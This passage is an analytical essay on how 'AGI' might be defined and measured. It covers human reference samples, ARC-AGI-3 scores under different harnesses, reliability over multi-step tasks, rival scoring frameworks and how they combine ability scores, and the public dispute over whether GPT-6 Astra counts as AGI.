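Psychology can't easily supply a more neutral standard, because much of its evidence comes from a small part of the world. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's population. Many were university students. The paper calls such people WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and shows that they are often unusual compared with other people.

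In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to have different lengths because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. American students needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, but San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly fooled. If the designers of a test used the students as their sample, they might conclude that people typically misjudge the lines and leave the task out. If they used the foragers, they would count judging the lines correctly as a typical human ability, and a machine that couldn't do it would fail.

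Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is only a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition. That may be too pessimistic, because AI researchers could set a human standard by specifying a sample of people, a list of tasks and a pass mark, much as countries set an alcohol limit for drivers. The standard would be precise, but whether a machine met it could depend on the sample, and the word "typical" doesn't specify which sample to use.

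## Under what conditions, and how reliably, must the tasks be done?

The word "can" doesn't specify how reliably or under what conditions something is done, and this causes more trouble in a definition of AGI than in everyday speech. Someone who says "I can bake a soufflé" might mean that she has done it once or that she nearly always succeeds, and she might need a recipe, her own oven and a free afternoon. We rarely ask about these things because we know roughly what to expect of a person who bakes, but we know much less about what to expect of a machine.

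Legg's minimal AGI must do the kinds of cognitive things "people can typically do". The word "typically" describes the people and doesn't specify how often the machine must succeed. Even for people, it could mean what most people can do or what people can do on most occasions. For example, most adults can add up a long restaurant bill, but many would get it wrong at the end of a party.

The 2007 definition requires problem-solving "in a variety of contexts" but does not specify how much the contexts must differ. It also does not specify how many attempts the machine may have, what tools and instructions it gets, how long it may take or how much it may cost.

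### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026, shows how much such conditions matter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, built it to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

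According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, a machine's score for a level depends on how many moves it takes compared with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the testers who completed the level. The foundation divides the baseline by the machine's number of moves and squares the result, so a machine that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Only moves count, so a machine can think for a long time before each one without lowering its score.

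Ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes per game, and earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Its standard is generous, because a game qualified if two of its ten testers finished it, although six or more finished many of them. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. This is compatible with the foundation's 100%, which doesn't measure how well people usually did.

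The leading AI models scored 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act during a test (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November with 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 100% score again came with an adapter for OpenAI's models.

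| Model | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write, but discards its private reasoning after each move. The adapter keeps that reasoning and also summarises the game record when it grows too long. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning-effort settings. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but never fell below 96.7% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra got that 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should have left little private reasoning to keep, so much of the improvement may have come from handling the record better.

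The Next Web also criticises a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

### Which setup is fair to a person?

The foundation originally argued for a bare setup because people at the testing centre had solved the games without prior practice, advice or tools, and it thought a general intelligence should be able to do the same. It also had evidence that a harness could make a model look more general than it was. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that scores with specially engineered harnesses partly measure the intelligence of the engineers.

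OpenAI objected in July 2026 that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion in the games came from the standard harness's settings rather than the model. Before each move, the model had to work the game out again from its past moves and some brief notes, whereas a human player remembers her earlier reasoning. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model also lost the oldest moves. When OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in ChatGPT, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

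ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to use one when comparing models, but it doesn't help much when comparing a model with a person, because the human testers didn't have to play from a notebook.

The foundation's own argument about people who walk in unprepared seems to support using the adapter, since those people brought their memories with them. The results with the Duke harness don't count against the adapter either, because OpenAI designed its features for long conversations in general, and they contain no advice about puzzle games.

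The standard harness still has some merit. ARC Prize can read the notes but can't see what the adapter preserves. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. A system that managed with only its notes would have shown that it can cope with a handicap, but we don't know how well people would cope with the same handicap, because ARC Prize didn't test them that way.

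ARC Prize now reports both scores and treats them as measures of different things. The choice between them matters less if the standard is the average tester, because Astra's 62.7% was already above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for people, even though the games in Astra's test were harder than the public ones. It matters more if the standard is a full score, which Astra reached only with the adapter.

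### A person with a calculator

"GPT-6 Astra" is the name of a model, but the 99.9% score is for the model and its harness together. Burnell and colleagues prefer to judge the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their products work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product performs in use. They add that the human brain also has modules with different functions.

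They admit that this has an awkward consequence. If a better harness makes a model more intelligent, then a person apparently becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Most of us would say the calculator makes the person better at arithmetic but not more intelligent, because the calculator does the sums.

So it matters which part of the work the aid does. In an example from Burnell and colleagues, a test of memory for historical events would measure something else if the system could search the internet. Internet search would be a fair aid in a test of writing history essays. OpenAI's adapter is more like a memory than a calculator, because it keeps track of what the model has already seen and thought but works out nothing about the game.

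A third harness, PRO-LONG, is harder to judge. It let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way through and others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize regards the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Astra wrote the programs itself, which is evidence of its intelligence, but the results might still be disallowed because the human testers couldn't do the same.

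Burnell and colleagues would give the people in the comparison the same tools as the machine. But if those tools include a computer for writing programs, only people who can program would benefit from it, so the human standard would depend heavily on how many programmers were in the sample.

Anyone who judges whole systems must also decide what counts as part of a system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. The society warns that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. A company's products might together do everything a person can do even if each was fairly narrow. Even a chess program would count as general if the "system" could include an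 engineer who stepped in whenever it got stuck.

### Once, usually or every time

A system that books business trips might need 20 steps for each booking, such as checking a date or entering a passport number. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the booking, it completes 0.95²⁰ of its bookings, or about 36%. To complete 90%, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

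Whether this system "can" book a trip depends on what we ask of it:

| What the system must do | Chance that it does so |
|---|---|
| Succeed at least once in ten attempts | 99% |
| Succeed at the first attempt | 36% |
| Succeed three times in a row | 5% |

Judging a system by the best of its ten attempts is reasonable for a mathematical proof, because a computer can check each attempt and discard the bad ones, but not for a booking if the system buys the wrong ticket each time it fails.

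The calculation also assumes that the system never corrects itself. If it detected and fixed half of its mistakes, each step would in effect succeed 97.5% of the time, and it would complete about 60% of its bookings. The self-understanding in the 2007 definition could affect performance in this way, because a system that can identify steps it is likely to get wrong can check them again.

Longer jobs are harder for such a system even if no single step is harder. It would complete a job of 4 steps about 81% of the time, but a job of 13 steps only about 51% of the time. The longest job it counts as able to do is therefore about three times as long if we require success half the time rather than four times in five.

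METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found a similar effect when it measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025, it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but anyone who reports a length still has to choose a success rate.

Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce "wildly different results" when it repeats a task, particularly a complex one with several steps. The models that took Humanity's First Exam were inconsistent even on simple everyday questions.

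People make mistakes too, so a human standard shouldn't require perfection. Someone who got each step of a 20-step booking right 98% of the time, and never checked their work, would complete only about two thirds of their bookings. A definition could require the machine to be as reliable as a person, but then somebody has to measure how often people succeed, not only whether they can.

### From the test centre to the office

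When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated the warning about GPT-6 Astra, while some technology leaders were saying that AGI had arrived. It reasoned that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

This bears on what "a variety of contexts" means. The foundation tried to make the games different from each other. Its designers considered two games probably too similar if they found a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. By this rule, the test contains about 135 contexts. An office manager might count only one, because every game is a silent puzzle on a coloured grid.

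Astra's scores were lower on tests that resemble office work. The AGI Society lists OpenAI-reported scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. These aren't directly comparable with the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, because that score is relative to human performance and people might also find some of the other tasks difficult. But they are a reason not to assume that a system that masters unfamiliar games will do equally well at unfamiliar work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the robustness of the model's abilities the key unanswered question and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

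The conditions also include the user. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. It is very useful to people who know how to set up a task for it, but most of the feedback he saw was negative. An expert who writes careful instructions and checks the results sees close to the model's best performance, while a busy employee who types one vague line sees how it performs under ordinary conditions. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and want researchers to measure both.

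An ability can also be too slow to be useful. Burnell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard quickly as well as correctly. For office work, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If an employer allowed an hour for each task, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would presumably drop.

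ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can", and it measures efficiency in moves. With the adapter and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it was much less efficient in money and energy. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each, while the human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain used on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

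The half-hour limit on each game also means ARC-AGI-3 measures only fast learning. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the material in front of them, and argue that a robust system should also retain new knowledge and skills over time. A new employee may need help finding things in the first week but be training someone else by the third month. To test whether a machine can do the same, researchers would have to leave it in the job for three months and decide whether it may keep its notes.

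## Do scoring frameworks remove the vagueness?

Between 2023 and 2026, three groups of researchers tried to replace phrases such as "what people can typically do" with scores. Each group chose abilities to test, people to compare machines with, and a way to turn the results into a verdict. Shane Legg co-authored two of these frameworks, and Gary Marcus, who had accused Legg of lowering the standard, co-authored the other.

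### Levels instead of a finishing line

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. The scale is similar to the one engineers use for self-driving cars, which describes stages on the way to full automation. The AGI scale rates a system's performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

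| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
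| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

In September 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level. It was still at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics, so its overall rating was "Emerging AGI".

Rival definitions of AGI can fit at different levels of the scale. Morris and colleagues match the Emerging level to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived, and the Exceptional level to OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most valuable work. Two people who disagreed about whether ChatGPT was AGI could still agree that it was Emerging and not yet Competent.

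"Levels of AGI" says Legg's definition fits its Competent level best, but this is doubtful. Above the Emerging level, the paper compares a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill. The median adult can't read a Latin poem, so a machine that can't either is no worse than a typical person. To be Competent at this task, though, the machine would have to read Latin as well as the median person who knows the language.

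Raters can easily lose track of the reference group. Morris and colleagues themselves rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but they should have compared it with people who can draw, according to their own rule.

The framework is less specific about generality. Physical tasks add to a system's generality but are not required. The framework does require some "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, because developers cannot prepare a system for every use. But Morris and colleagues do not propose a list of tasks, and they expect that any good benchmark would have to keep growing.

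Morris and colleagues also set three different standards for how many tasks a system must pass. A Competent AGI has to reach the median on "most" cognitive tasks. But testers can show that a system isn't AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. They then suggest that the required share is probably "a very high percentage" but not 100%, since people are inconsistent too. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet only the first of these standards. Morris and colleagues call the right share an open research question.

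### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. It scores each system from 0% to 100% against a list of abilities, where 100% means AGI.

Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence. Researchers built the theory by giving people many tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, but are not especially good at rotating shapes in their heads, vocabulary and history probably belong to one broad ability and rotation to another. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory in some form.

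The framework has ten broad abilities, worth ten points each:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
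| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
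| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not retain anything new from one day to the next. This is a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others.

The totals depend partly on the grader's judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they don't supply a fixed exam. Anyone may grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of a fixed exam makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the test, but two graders may give the same system different totals. The scores also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, the framework's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

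It is unclear who the well-educated adult is. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they measure abilities such people frequently have, not the combined abilities of all of them. But they also write that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which takes more than a degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus, which is worth two points, or could not give the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, a sample science question. A blind professor would lose all ten points for visual processing and another four for visual working memory.

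Burnell and colleagues criticize attempts like this one for lacking robust comparisons with people. Without those comparisons, we can't tell what an actual well-educated adult would score.

### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

GPT-5's ten scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. Here are four ways to combine them:

- Add them up. The total is 57 out of 100. This rule assumes that strengths fully make up for weaknesses, because a point in mathematics is worth exactly as much as a point in memory.
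- Take the lowest score, which is 0. Strengths now make up for nothing, and the result can't rise until the weakest ability improves.
- Take the geometric mean, which means multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root. The result is again 0, because any zero makes the whole product zero. Among scores above zero, strengths make up for weaknesses in proportion, so doubling one score cancels out halving another.
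- Count the abilities with at least half marks. There are five out of ten. This rule ignores how far a score is above or below the line, so a 4 is as bad as a 0.

Under the same rules, GPT-4 gets 27, 0, 0 and two out of ten. Adding the scores or counting half marks shows a big improvement between the two models, but the other two rules show none.

Small changes also have different effects under different rules. The next table shows the effect of adding one point to GPT-5's memory storage score, and of combining memory storage and retrieval into one ability scored as the average of the two.

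| Rule | As scored | With one point for storage | With one ability for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 58% | 61% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Abilities with half marks | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 9 |

A single point raises the geometric mean from zero to nearly 50%. In the last column, GPT-5 hasn't improved, but dividing memory differently removes its zero, and it now reaches half marks in most abilities. This division is plausible, since earlier versions of the CHC theory treated storage and retrieval as one ability, and Burnell and colleagues list a single faculty for memory. Merging other abilities can lower the score. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one ability, GPT-5's average would fall to 47%.

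Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to replace the average. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a system that completely lacks an essential ability can't be general however high its other scores are. The proposal uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

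Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls further it gets closer and closer to the lowest score. Fourati doesn't choose one value, but averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 then scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati started from a slightly earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.)

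Because GPT-5 scores zero for memory, its result should strictly be 0 for every *p* of 0 or below. Fourati instead replaces the zero with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16%. With a replacement a thousand times larger, the geometric mean would be about 31%, and with one a thousand times smaller, about 8%. No memory test could tell these replacements apart, so the 16% reflects a technical convenience more than GPT-5's abilities. The choice of replacement also affects the 24%.

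Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult puzzle test, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because similar scores on two tests don't show that the tests measure the same thing.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part, and they warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Their definition of AGI requires 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks in every ability. This is an all-tasks standard, so averaging affects only how close other systems seem to be to AGI.

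Strengths also make up for weaknesses within each of the ten abilities. GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for reasoning although it scored zero on inferring unstated sorting rules, which was worth one point. When Fourati used a weighted geometric mean within that ability as well, the reasoning score dropped from 70% to 19%. A strict averaging rule therefore gets stricter as abilities are divided into more parts, because a system has more chances to score zero.

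### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score. Their March 2026 framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. It also includes problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic faculties.

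Researchers would test a system on each of the ten faculties, using tasks that developers haven't seen, and give the same tasks to a large sample of people. They would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty. These percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues want to sample people widely, but they would include only adults with at least an upper secondary education because they also want to know how systems will cope with real situations. These situations call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, and often through schooling.

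In a profile, a zero stays visible beside nine good scores, but readers still have to decide what the profile means. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", and one that lags behind people in any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This standard covers every faculty, just as an all-tasks standard covers every task. Most people would probably fail it too, because they would fall below the median in at least one of the ten faculties.

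Each percentage combines several scores. The memory faculty covers facts, particular events, skills, remembering to do something later, and discarding outdated information. Burnell and colleagues write that the simplest approach would be to aggregate the results of all the tasks within a faculty. A system that knew an encyclopaedia by heart but remembered nothing from yesterday might then score above the human median for memory. They also mention more sophisticated statistical methods but do not choose one.

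So far the framework has profiles only for three hypothetical systems. In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science competition website, launched a contest to design tests for five of the faculties. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, lists them as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues list collecting human results as a separate step in their plan. AwarenessBench, described earlier, compared models with people, but its 36 participants aren't a representative sample.

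### Hands, voices and reaction times

The frameworks exclude different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". But they give three points for the quality of a system's synthetic voice and one for how well it moves a mouse pointer, both of which depend partly on output machinery.

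Burnell and colleagues list controlling a body or a robot under generation, along with writing and speaking. A chatbot without a body might therefore score lower in their framework, depending on how much motor control counts within generation. They are more lenient about the senses, noting that a system may not need all of them to behave intelligently.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as one of the ten abilities, as in CHC theory, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. If speed were excluded, GPT-5's average score would be 60%.

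Metacognition is the most interesting difference. The 2007 definition put self-understanding first, Morris and colleagues regard metacognition as essential to generality, and Burnell and colleagues include it among their ten faculties. It isn't one of the ten abilities in the AGI score, so a system could get 100% without being tested directly on whether it knows its own limits.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight abilities equally to "prioritize breadth", and admit that other weights could be reasonable. This aim explains why no ability dominates, but not the weights within each ability. Speech recognition is worth four points and planning only one, although a deaf person who plans well seems more generally intelligent than someone who hears perfectly but can't plan at all.

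### Does a test measure the same thing in a machine?

A doctor can get a rough idea of someone's fitness by timing them as they climb three flights of stairs, because a person needs a good heart and lungs to climb quickly. A lift would also get a fast time, but it has no heart or lungs, so the time wouldn't be evidence of fitness.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it "an ontological error" to treat an AI's score on a human intelligence test or exam as strong evidence of a human-like trait. Psychologists check what a test score means by studying a particular group of people, and the score may not mean the same thing outside that group. Before comparing two groups, they look for measurement invariance, which means that equal scores reflect equal amounts of the same underlying ability in both.

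The objection applies to the list of abilities as well as to the individual tests. CHC theory groups skills together because they correlate in people, but they may not correlate in machines. GPT-5, for example, got full marks on working memory for text, none for sounds and a quarter of the marks for images. Its working memory score of 4 out of 10 averages these results and may not describe any single ability.

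Hendrycks and colleagues cite research finding that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. So scores on different tests may well rise together in machines, as they do in people. But if that happens because bigger models are better at nearly everything, the correlation is little evidence about whether machine abilities divide into the same ten groups as ours.

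*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) offers some direct evidence that human tests can mislead. It examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, and concluded that researchers should not assume such tests are valid for language models. A model might score low for sexism and still treat women unfairly in use. Tests of ability are less vulnerable than these tests of attitudes, because a model that solves an equation has solved it, whatever process it used, and sometimes we only want to know whether it can.

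The frameworks' designers saw at least part of the problem. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers and should be checked first. Hendrycks and colleagues treat success on a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient, and advise graders to reword questions in case a model has seen them in training. Rewording helps expose memorised answers, but it doesn't show that working memory is a single ability in a machine. Burnell and colleagues want several kinds of test for each faculty. They accept that researchers don't yet know how a weakness in one faculty affects real work, and say that nobody should deploy a system without testing it on the job it will do.

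The two groups disagree about how much a system's inner workings matter. Suppose a chatbot can repeat yesterday's shopping list because it saves notes about every conversation and searches them. Burnell and colleagues could count this as memory, because their framework covers what a system achieves and not how. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that looking things up is no substitute for memory that learns from experience. But one of their example questions for memory storage asks for a grocery list, so a grader who looked only at the answer might give the chatbot the points.

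### Is generality relative to a mix of tasks?

GPT-5's score of 57% depends on weighting every ability equally. The model would score 100% if all the weight were on mathematics and 0% if it were all on memory storage. Other weights can produce any total in between.

Majumdar turned this point into a general argument in January 2026. A task distribution specifies how often each kind of task comes up. An accountant's work has a different distribution from a nurse's, and the same assistant may do well at one and badly at the other. Majumdar proves that if a critic may choose any distribution, a system's lowest possible average score equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes that "AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies a task distribution, a measure of performance and a limit on resources.

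Majumdar also argues that a small change in the tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose an AGI must succeed at 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds at 97% of the tasks in one office. If the office replaces a random 3% of its tasks with ones the system can never do, the success rate falls to 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, and the system no longer qualifies.

This result is weaker than it may sound. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can overturn a verdict, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the standard allows, which is 5% here. A system with a 99% success rate would still succeed about 96% of the time after the same replacement. Only a system already at the pass mark can fail because of a tiny change.

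Majumdar is right that AGI is a relative term, but many useful words are relative in the same way. A salary that makes someone rich in one country may be modest in another, and we deal with this by naming the country. Majumdar's argument counts against anyone who calls a system AGI regardless of what people ask it to do. It counts less against Hendrycks and colleagues, who name their tasks and weights and had already written that their results depended on these choices.

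An all-tasks standard still depends on which tasks are on the list, even though changing their weights doesn't change the lowest score. Majumdar rejects such standards partly because adding one adversarially chosen task can determine the result.

Majumdar's own definition shows how hard it is to write good conditions for AGI. It has nine, including breadth, learning and robustness. One requires that access to tools improve a system's average performance by a fixed amount. A system that already got full marks without tools could not improve, so it would not count as AGI.

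### Which choices have reasons behind them?

Any definition of AGI has to make four choices. The frameworks give arguments for some of these choices, make others without showing why the chosen option is better than similar ones, and leave some open.

| Choice | Levels of AGI (2023) | AGI score (2025) | Cognitive profile (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Argument for including learning; no list | Argument for the ten abilities; decree for the individual tests | Argument for the ten faculties; tests still to come |
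| People | Decree: skilled adults | Decree: a highly proficient, well-educated adult | Argument: adults with an upper secondary education |
| Conditions | Argument for judging what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it; tools left open | Mostly left to the grader | Argument for giving people and machines the same instructions and tools |
| Combination | Left open | Decree: equal weights, and 100% for AGI | No total; left open within each faculty |

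The arguments for the choice of tasks are the strongest, because the designers could draw on a century of psychology, although that research was on people. The arguments for the choice of reference group are weaker. Burnell and colleagues have a good reason to prefer adults who went to school over a sample that includes small children, but it doesn't justify setting the cutoff at upper secondary education rather than a few years earlier or later. Hendrycks and colleagues look to humans because they are the only known example of general intelligence, but that reason applies equally to people who left school at fifteen.

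A stipulated rule can be sensible if people know about it and it suits their purpose. The rule for combining scores needs the most care because it can change the result most. Two graders who agreed on every one of GPT-5's marks could report totals of 57% and 0% if they combined those marks differently.

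## Was GPT-6 Astra AGI, and by whose definition?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president suggested the same day that Astra might be AGI, and three days later the head of Nvidia said outright that it was. Shane Legg, Gary Marcus and others disagreed. Both sides were looking at much the same test results, so at least part of the disagreement must have been about what "AGI" means.

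### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, raised the subject at a press briefing, saying he expected people to look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that he left readers to decide for themselves but said "I think we're there". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that contracts no longer depended on the term and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

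He was more tentative in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't happened like that. He now thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is partly a prediction about how people will use the term "AGI", which a survey could check.

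Brockman doesn't define AGI in any of these remarks. He comes close in the interview, where he says the real question is whether a system operates as you would expect "a real AI" to, learning from you and adapting to your needs. But "a real AI" is no clearer than "AGI". Reporters turned to OpenAI's own definitions instead and chose different ones. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the charter, which defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while Constantin used "generally smarter than humans". Readers would therefore judge Astra by the jobs it can do or by how clever it seems, depending on which article they read.

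Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". Huang mentioned the number of chips and promised more, but he didn't define AGI. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, which gave him a motive for making the claim but doesn't make it false.

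Huang had already said in March that AI had achieved AGI. The podcaster Lex Fridman had defined it for him as an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, as Fortune (2026) reports. On an earnings call shortly before his September post, Huang called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot. Goertzel and Pennachin would classify an AI that works only for certain tasks as narrow AI.

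### Why the critics disagreed

Legg told the Financial Times it was too early to declare AGI. He kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技. He also said that Astra could do some impressive things but in his view didn't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. The 凤凰网科技 report gives that definition as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* work, but OpenAI's charter includes physical work too. If Legg is right that Astra falls short on cognitive work alone, it falls even further short of the charter's definition.

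Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But Goertzel is a mathematician and can do much that most people can't, so Astra might fit his description and still be far more capable than the typical adult. His complaint counts more against calling Astra full AGI than against calling it minimal AGI.

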